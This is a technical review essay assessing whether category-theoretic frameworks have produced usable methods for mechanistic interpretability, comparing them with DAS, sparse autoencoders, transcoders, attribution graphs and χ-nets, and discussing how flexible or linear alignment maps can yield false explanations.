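
The algorithm sorts the models from most to least detailed and tests neighbouring pairs first. An eigenvalue test removes pairs that cannot be related. For each remaining pair, whose distributions are mixtures of Gaussians, a solver alternates between matching the mixture components and improving V. Whenever the algorithm finds abstractions from model 1 to model 2 and from model 2 to model 3, it adds the link from 1 to 3 without solving for it. A chain of ten models has 45 pairs, but the nine links between neighbours imply the other 36.

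This saving depends on the fact that abstractions compose, which has an ordinary proof that doesn't need category theory. Filling in implied links is likewise a routine operation on graphs. The algorithm also accepts any pair whose mismatch is below a small threshold, so errors could build up along a chain of accepted links.

The eigenvalue test is a stricter version of the 2025 test. If the low-level covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3, a high-level model with two variables must have one eigenvalue between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3. This checkable condition is new for abstractions of this kind, but it follows from a classical theorem about eigenvalues. All 45 pairs in the main synthetic experiment passed the test, so it did not reduce the work there.

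That experiment used ten models, each with 2 to 20 variables. The algorithm never reported an abstraction that did not exist, and it found more of the real ones when the solver could make up to 50 attempts instead of 10. D'Acunto and colleagues also built a simulated trading system with five agents, using real returns for portfolios of 5 and 10 industries. When it was given the grouping of industries, the algorithm recovered all the links they had built in.

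D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa mention mechanistic interpretability as a field where their framework is relevant, but neither they nor the teams behind the two earlier algorithms used a trained neural network as the low-level model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) takes a different approach, based on the structure of causal graphs. It considers systems in which many low-level variables play similar roles, as genes or neurons may, so that a few hidden factors can summarise their connections. It proves that an existing algorithm for learning causal graphs then identifies a model of the factors that is a causal abstraction of the system. This is a harder problem, because the researcher does not supply the high-level model.

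### Matching structure with behaviour

In the second line of work, researchers start from the network and study how to divide it into parts that people can understand. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) describe AI models as string diagrams together with a concrete process for each box. They show that a wide range of models fit this description, including neural networks, whose computational graphs are already string diagrams. But they stress that drawing the diagram doesn't explain the model, because someone still has to say what the wires and boxes mean.

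Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, build on this idea. Write f for the function that a box f computes. An interpretation has two parts: I_S assigns an explanation to each box in the diagram, and I_C assigns an explanation to each function. The two must agree:

I_S(f) = I_C(f).

This commuting condition stops people from labelling a component by its position in the network without checking what it computes. It also means that two boxes with the same function get the same explanation. In the four-neuron adding network, h1 and h3 must both be explained as "the sum of the first two digits", although only h3 affects the output, a difference that the wiring has to show.

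Applying the condition to a whole network makes the explanation depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, because I_S(D) = I_C(D) when D is the full diagram. The person's procedure for adding three digits and the rival that adds B and C first would get the same explanation. Gauderis and colleagues criticise saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a prediction, for the same failure to distinguish mechanisms. They allow partial interpretations in practice, and a partial interpretation that explains components but not the whole function avoids the problem. However, their proof of an upper bound on the length of an explanation applies the condition to the whole network.

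### Compressive refinement and the parsimony criterion

Many interpretations satisfy the commuting condition, including useless ones that describe every component as "a mathematical function". To choose among them, Gauderis and colleagues turn to minimum description length, the principle that the best description needs the fewest bits, counting the bits needed to correct its errors. They require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component's function within a chosen tolerance. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the smallest total of

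bits for the wiring + bits for the functions in the boxes + bits for explaining those functions.

The first two terms make up the representation complexity, which we can calculate from the network. The third is the interpretation complexity, which depends on what the reader already understands.

A refinement replaces boxes with diagrams of other boxes while leaving the functions unchanged, much as a mechanism-level abstraction unpacks each high-level mechanism. It is compressive if it does not increase the representation complexity. For example, a linear map from 100 numbers to 100 numbers can be stored as a 100 × 100 matrix. If the matrix has rank 5, it is the product of a 100 × 5 matrix and a 5 × 100 matrix, so all the information passes through five numbers. We can then replace one box that holds 10,000 numbers with two that hold 1,000 in total, which saves 72,000 bits at 8 bits per number.

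Gauderis and colleagues illustrate their measure by counting 16 bits for each box or wire. One box with two wires takes 48 bits, and two boxes with three wires take 80. The extra box and wire therefore add 32 bits, which leaves a net reduction of 71,968 bits. Under their parsimony criterion, the refinement gives a shorter overall description if explaining the new boxes takes no more than this many bits beyond what the old box took. Suppose the only extra explanation needed is a 1,000-character description of each of the five numbers in the middle. At 8 bits per character, these descriptions take 40,000 bits, so the refinement meets the criterion.

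The criterion just rearranges the inequality "new total ≤ old total". Applying it requires a measure of how hard the parts are to explain, and Gauderis and colleagues offer no general one. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to networks that people find easier to interpret. Any compressive refinement then satisfies the criterion automatically, but only because choosing such a code assumes a link between compression and understanding. They acknowledge this, and present as a conjecture the idea that humans can understand a capable model's most important behaviour.

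The rank-5 example also shows how much depends on the code. If the two factors are U and W, then UR and R⁻¹W give the same product for every invertible 5 × 5 matrix R, and each pair takes 1,000 numbers to write down. The five middle numbers might represent separate concepts for one choice of R and mixtures that nobody can name for another, but a code that counts every number gives both the same length. A code that counts only non-zero weights can sometimes distinguish them. For example, the original adding network, with its neurons h1 and h2, has seven non-zero weights, but it has five when rewritten with s = A + B and k = C.

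The paper's appendices contain a proof of the bound, a table that sorts existing interpretability methods by how closely each follows the network's own components, and a bit count for an invented classifier of animals and their colours. A single dense matrix for this classifier takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into three connected boxes reduces the total to 1,824, and removing an unnecessary connection reduces it to 1,744. The appendices contain no experiments on trained networks.

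Multiplying two of the remaining boxes, which are linear maps in sequence, shortens the description further. This replaces two boxes containing 136 numbers with one containing 64, reduces the total to 1,136 bits, and removes the intermediate step. The strict definition of a refinement rules this out because a refinement never merges boxes, but Gauderis and colleagues also allow a looser definition that compares only the network's overall function. Under that definition, a search for short descriptions may remove the steps that an interpretability researcher wants to find.

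The method therefore relies mainly on minimum description length. We can describe a network as a graph of functions, count the bits and state the parsimony criterion without mentioning functors. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey had already used description length to evaluate sparse autoencoders in 2024. Category theory supplies a common format for comparing methods and the requirement that explanations of the parts combine into an explanation of the whole, but programmers already work under the same requirement when they replace part of a program with equivalent code.

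### Tensor networks

Gauderis and colleagues suggest using tensor networks to make compression practical, and cite early results. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a tensor network is a set of tensors connected by multiplication and summation. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduces the χ-net, a neural network that unfolds into a tensor network. Each layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, instead of using the usual activation function. A layer can therefore compute products such as x₁x₂, and a network with L layers can compute polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ.

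This makes the weights easier to analyse. We can write any function of this kind as a combination of squares, for example

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4.

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the eigenvectors of the matrix that represents the product. Researchers can use this eigendecomposition to find which input patterns raise or lower the result, without running the network on any data.

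For several layers, Dooms and colleagues use an algorithm called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation:

1. Working from input to output, split each layer into a part that preserves lengths and angles and a remainder. Move the remainder into the next layer.
2. Working back from the output, calculate how much each direction between layers contributes to the whole network, and rank the directions.
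3. Remove the lowest-ranked directions.

The ranking can reveal structure that an analysis of single layers misses. Suppose one layer passes on 100 directions equally, and the next layer uses only five of them. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the first layer gives 100 equally important directions, while ODT gives five because it takes the next layer into account.

Dooms and colleagues trained a χ-net with three hidden layers, each 256 dimensions wide, to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They then estimated how many directions effectively matter at each connection between layers:

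| Connection | SVD of separate layers | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| First | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Second | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Third | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Fourth | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70% of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The first two hidden layers were nearly linear, since about 90% of the size of their weights came from products with a constant. This let them trace directions in the last hidden layer back to the image, where the directions looked like typical digits.

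These results are a practical gain, although on a small scale, because they provide a better procedure and a new finding about a trained network. The network was about 85% accurate. At each depth tested, χ-nets scored between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points below ordinary networks, so the abstract's description of their accuracy as equal is too favorable. The method works only on networks built in this way. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the width, and the memory with the third. A layer 4,096 dimensions wide, a common size in language models, would need about 65,000 times as much computation as one with 256, and about 4,000 times as much memory. The error bound limits the change to the network's tensor but not the loss of accuracy.

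Category theory made a small contribution to ODT. Dooms and colleagues prove the algorithm's steps with string diagrams, in which a length-preserving layer cancels against its mirror image, and the diagrams make it easy to see how the layers unfold into a tree. But they modelled the algorithm on the hierarchical singular value decomposition, which numerical analysts had developed by 2010. The analysis of eigenvectors also predates ODT. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) applied it to small image classifiers and language models, and showed that TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, could be fine-tuned to use bilinear layers. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis and reported interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. Both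 papers describe the method in terms of tensors and eigenvectors.

The most recent work in this line, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), studies an existing language model, Qwen 3.5, without changing its layers. It trains autoencoders on the model's activations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents features as single directions, but these reconstruct the products of all pairs of activations, so one feature can cover a curved region that spans several directions. One feature responds selectively to years, and another to words connected with the United States. Features that combined several directions reconstructed the activations more accurately than features limited to one. The method cannot distinguish an activation x from −x, because both give the same products.

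They cite compositional interpretability as a reason to want features whose interactions can be calculated, and minimum description length as a reason to measure the complexity of the features. Quadratic functions suit both aims, since adding the coefficients of two quadratic functions gives another quadratic function. The categorical work helped motivate the design, but the autoencoder and its training use only the algebra of quadratic functions.

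## The analysis of large trained networks

The objection that category theory has produced no new technique for large trained networks is easier to check than the others, because researchers use only a few techniques and say where they got them. For each technique used on language models in 2025 and 2026, we can check where it came from and whether any step depended on a categorical result.

### Searching for variables in language models

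Researchers first used distributed alignment search (DAS) on small networks, but in 2023 Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learned how many directions each variable needs. They asked Alpaca whether a price lay between two limits, and found that it compared the price with each limit separately and kept the results as two yes-or-no variables. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits this work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies DAS to Llama, a family of models from Meta, and concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclical concepts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a way to diagnose and improve proposed causal abstractions of language models.

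Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same models and tasks. One task is adding two-digit numbers, and the high-level model carries the one, as children learn to do at school. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. Moving the 0 into the first sum should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives interchange-intervention accuracies for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaged over layers and sets of test pairs:

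| High-level variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | All neurons in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS did best on all three, but it has an advantage. It uses the high-level model to build its directions, whereas the sparse autoencoders learned their features beforehand and used the high-level model only to select among them. Scores for the carry were low, with DAS reaching only 65% even in the best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not carry at all, or may represent the carry in a way that linear directions don't capture.

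Entrants in a later competition tried more flexible versions of DAS on the benchmark. One variant passes the rotated features through a nonlinear function. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that, on the same Llama model, this variant raised the average for continents from 75% to 84% and for countries from 58% to 70%, but left the average for the carry at 53%. They warn that a flexible method can find features that are not in the model, and ask for more controls.

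The benchmark also compares ways of finding which connections inside a model matter for a task. Patching every connection separately takes too long on a large model, so the most successful method uses gradients to estimate the effects. A standard task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The score measures how far the preference for the right name produced by the selected connections differs from the full model's, so 0 is ideal. On GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the gradient method scored 0.03, while connections chosen at random scored 0.75.

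### Features, graphs and parameters

Sparse autoencoders are the most familiar way to look for features without first proposing an algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces them to decades of work on sparse coding, which began as a way to represent signals with few active components. By mid-2024 researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters. On the benchmark, however, the selected features did no better than selected neurons.

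A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate one component of the network rather than to reconstruct activations, so it describes a computation as well as its result. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders for circuit analysis in 2024. On language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and human interpretability.

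To make attribution graphs, researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of a model with transcoders that can write to several later layers, then graphed how the active features influence each other on a particular prompt. In 2025 they applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". Swapping in the features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

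Parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2025, writes a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. They tested it on toy networks. In one, which stores five features in two dimensions, they recovered a separate component for each feature. Their objective comes from the minimum description length principle, which Gauderis and colleagues later combined with category theory.

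None of these methods needed a result from category theory. DAS comes from ordinary causal abstraction, and the others come from sparse coding, gradient-based attribution and data compression.

### Looking for a categorical contribution

The survey's table of contents indicates how little the field uses category theory. The main text is more than 120 pages long and has headings for sparse autoencoders, transcoders and methods of finding circuits. Causal abstraction has a subsection in an appendix on mathematical foundations, and no heading mentions category theory.

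Gauderis and colleagues classify current methods. In their scheme, a transcoder must match the component it replaces, so it cannot reveal a computation that spans several components. Attribution graphs only have to preserve the behaviour of the whole model, so a node in the graph need not correspond to any particular part of the original. The classification describes this trade-off usefully, but researchers had built both methods before it existed.

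Diagrams have contributed more than theorems to the analysis of large trained networks. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) credits Taylor with using Penrose notation in 2024 to reverse-engineer components of trained transformers, such as induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In Penrose notation, boxes represent arrays of numbers and wires represent sums over their shared dimensions. String diagrams generalise this notation. The 2026 paper uses it to design new interpretable networks and turn the drawings directly into code. Both works use the notation to write down linear algebra, and neither needs a functor or a natural transformation between models.

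As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have applied the definitions of Lorenz and Tull, or the work of Englberger and Dhami or of Gauderis and colleagues, to a language model. The closest work is the study of Qwen 3.5 by Dooms and colleagues, but its method does not need category theory. Companies could have unpublished work that is an exception, but the sceptics' objection holds on the public record.

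### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction has a problem that its categorical version inherits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task.

A variant of the adding network shows how. It has two hidden neurons:

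h1 = A + B + C,  h2 = 100A + 10B + C,  output = h1.

The second neuron writes the digits side by side, so the input (1, 2, 3) gives h2 = 123. It has no effect on the output, and the network adds all three digits in a single step. Now choose any function g and replace h1 with the coordinate

p = h1 − g(h2),

leaving h2 as it is. We can always undo this by adding g(h2) back, however complicated g is. If we take p from a source and keep h2 from the base, the output becomes the source's p plus the base's g(h2). By choosing g, we can therefore make the network appear to follow whatever intermediate step we like. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (0, 5, 6), three choices give:

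| Proposed algorithm | g(h2) | p on the source | Output after the swap | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute A + B, then add C | Last digit of h2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Compute B + C, then add A | First digit of h2 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Compute A + B + C − A × B, then add A × B | Product of the first two digits of h2 | 11 | 13 | 13 |

All three score 100% over the million pairs of base and source, even the implausible last one, but none of them describes how the network adds. Requiring the map to be linear would have ruled out even the first. A weighted combination of h1 and h2 gives A and B equal weight only if it leaves out h2, and then C gets the same weight too, so no direction represents A + B alone.

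The general proof builds such a map layer by layer. It assumes that there are countably many inputs, as there are with texts, and that the activations in each layer determine the input. The map can then compute the value each variable of the algorithm should have from the activations, and store each value in its own coordinate. The proof also assumes that every output is reachable from every layer, so the map back to the neurons can send each patched combination to a state that produces the predicted output. The network must solve the task, each layer needs at least one spare neuron to hold everything else, and the variables of the algorithm have to fit into the layers in order.

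The hidden layer of the original adding network keeps only the sum of A and B, so no map, however flexible, can match the network to the algorithm that adds B and C first. We can rule out few algorithms this way in language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations in every layer.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

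The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the DAS experiments with three kinds of map: groups of neurons, orthogonal matrices, and reversible neural networks, which chain many steps like the one that produced p.

On the hierarchical-equality task with orthogonal maps, the algorithm was much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, which is a familiar result. With reversible networks as the maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. An untrained network still scored above 80% with the most complex maps.

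Later experiments used Pythia, a set of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to name the person who receives something, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then outputs the other name.

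With a flexible map in the middle layer, the algorithm could be matched to untrained models of every size with a score of 100%, although these models cannot do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the proof does not cover this result. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be matched to them after training, with somewhat lower scores. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, the match was nearly perfect at every checkpoint before and after that, whereas the scores of the orthogonal maps rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

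The flexible maps failed one test, in which the training and test sentences contained different names. Their scores on the test sentences were low, so the maps had learned something about particular names. Testing on new vocabulary is therefore a sensible precaution, but it cannot solve the problem in general. In the adding example, "the first digit of h2" is a simple rule that works for every input, but the explanation it supports is false.

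### Whether the formalism could supply a restriction

The account of DAS given by Lorenz and Tull allows any invertible change of coordinates that keeps the inputs separate and creates no cycles. The coordinate p meets both requirements. If g picks out the first digit of h2, the rewritten network is

p = B + C,  h2 = 100A + 10B + C,  output = p + (first digit of h2).

Setting p to any number t gives the output t + A, as does setting B + C to t in the proposed algorithm. The consistency equation holds for all the do-queries, so the algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network that never computes B + C.

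Their stricter, mechanism-level condition rejects this particular match, because the output depends on h2, which carries B and C around the intermediate variable. But one spare neuron is enough to get past it. Suppose that the network also has a neuron h3 that is always 0, and let

q = h3 + (first digit of h2),  p = h1 − q.

Together with h2, these coordinates determine all three neurons, so the change is still invertible. Now q = A, p = B + C and the output is p + q, so every mechanism matches the algorithm's. Real networks have far more spare dimensions, so checking mechanisms offers little protection unless we also restrict the map.

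Category theory does provide a natural way to restrict which translations are allowed. We can pick a class of permitted translations and require it to be closed under composition, meaning that applying two permitted translations in a row gives another permitted one. Rotations and invertible linear maps satisfy this requirement. Reversible networks with at most eight layers don't, because chaining two of them can give sixteen layers. The requirement would matter to anyone who wants abstractions to compose, but it doesn't determine whether to permit rotations, linear maps or something more flexible. Making that choice requires knowing how networks store information. For the same reason, Sutter and colleagues define abstraction relative to a chosen class of maps, and they do so in ordinary notation.

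Another possibility is to penalize complexity. Gauderis and colleagues count the complexity of explaining a model's parts, and note that it can rise when nonlinear components replace ones that align linearly with human concepts. In principle, a rule for extracting digits from a neuron would then be penalized more than a weighted sum. But without an agreed measure of complexity, a researcher can't say how accurate a map must be to justify its complexity. Researchers faced the same question with probes, small models trained to read information out of activations, and Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved.

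### Linear maps can mislead too

A practical response is to use linear maps and accept that they will miss some variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this by noting that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do contain such representations.

However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also support false explanations. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. In this model, one direction, n, controls the verb, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Another direction, g, records the subject's gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and does not affect the verb.

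We can make a linear change of coordinates from g and n to g and n − g. Take "The man next to the counter" as the base, so that g = −1, n = −1 and n − g = 0. If we replace g with +1 from a sentence about a woman and keep n − g at 0, n also becomes +1, and the model continues with "are". The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model contains no such rule. It creates this link by using one direction to read the gender and another to change the verb.

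A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in g to n. Here that would move n from −1 to 0, but a stronger gender signal would move it further. Sutter and colleagues used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, and DAS found parasite features in both tasks they tested, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They distinguish these cases from the misleading directions that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described, which relied on a dormant direction. In the parasite cases, the model regularly uses the direction that changes its output.

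They conclude that high interchange-intervention accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. This also affects the benchmark scores, because a method could gain accuracy by finding parasite features. The mechanism-level condition might help in some of these cases. In the sentence example, the coordinate n − g still depends on the gender and feeds the verb, so gender reaches the verb by a path that bypasses the proposed variable. The condition would flag that path, but it also flags many harmless ones, as the residual network example showed earlier.

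### How long theory takes to become a method

Defenders of the categorical work can reply that it is too early to judge. Englberger and Dhami posted their paper in October 2025, and Lorenz and Tull posted theirs in February 2026. Ordinary causal abstraction took about five years to reach large language models. Beckers and Halpern defined constructive abstraction in 2018, Geiger and colleagues tested neural networks with interchange interventions in 2021, and researchers applied DAS to Alpaca in 2023. At that pace, a categorical method for large networks would not be expected until about 2030.

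The comparison is less favourable if we start from the earlier categorical papers. Rischel defined his category of abstractions in 2020. That line of work led to learning algorithms, but after six years it had not produced a method for language models. One reason may be that the researchers were mostly interested in other scientific problems.

DAS is the best evidence that abstract theory can lead to a method, because the theory specifies the predictions on which DAS trains its directions. Activation patching is weaker evidence, because researchers would probably have developed it without a theory of abstraction. Asiaee describes a second line of work in which researchers arrived at similar interventions through causal mediation analysis, which separates the direct and indirect effects of a cause.

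Both versions of the theory also take the high-level model as given, which limits their use in practice. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) argues that interchange-intervention accuracy requires researchers to propose an algorithm before they have studied the model, which confines the method to tasks that they can specify completely. That would allow adding numbers but rule out writing a helpful reply to a customer. Gauderis and colleagues hope that compressive refinement will supply candidate algorithms for DAS to test. This would be a useful contribution, but they have not yet tried it on a trained network.

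### Firmer foundations or better task results

Many interpretability researchers agree that the field's concepts need work. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey and a large group of colleagues from companies, universities and non-profits wrote that current methods need conceptual as well as practical improvements. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and cite calls for results that others can reproduce and refute. These are not requests for category theory, but they do mean that some researchers would be interested in a better definition.

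In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now favour problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and measure their progress on concrete proxy tasks. Earlier that year, the team had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An elegant account of sparse autoencoders would not have changed that result. Barez and colleagues call the team's new approach pragmatic interpretability, and contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding.

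For someone who wants to detect harmful requests, the pragmatic standard is hard to dispute, because a detector can be judged by whether it works on new requests, even if no one knows which algorithm the model runs. The categorical papers do not yet report any results on large networks that meet this standard. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark accepts new methods, so a categorical method could be tested there. A search restricted by the mechanism-level condition would be an obvious candidate.

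But such a search might well lower the benchmark score while improving the explanations. The benchmark's test for causal variables gives a higher score when outputs agree after a swap, and a parasite feature can make them agree. Penalising such features requires an account of what makes an explanation false even though its predictions are correct, and a higher score on the same test can't provide one. A fairer trial would build a known algorithm into a network, as the benchmark already does to test methods for finding connections, and count how often each search returns a false explanation.
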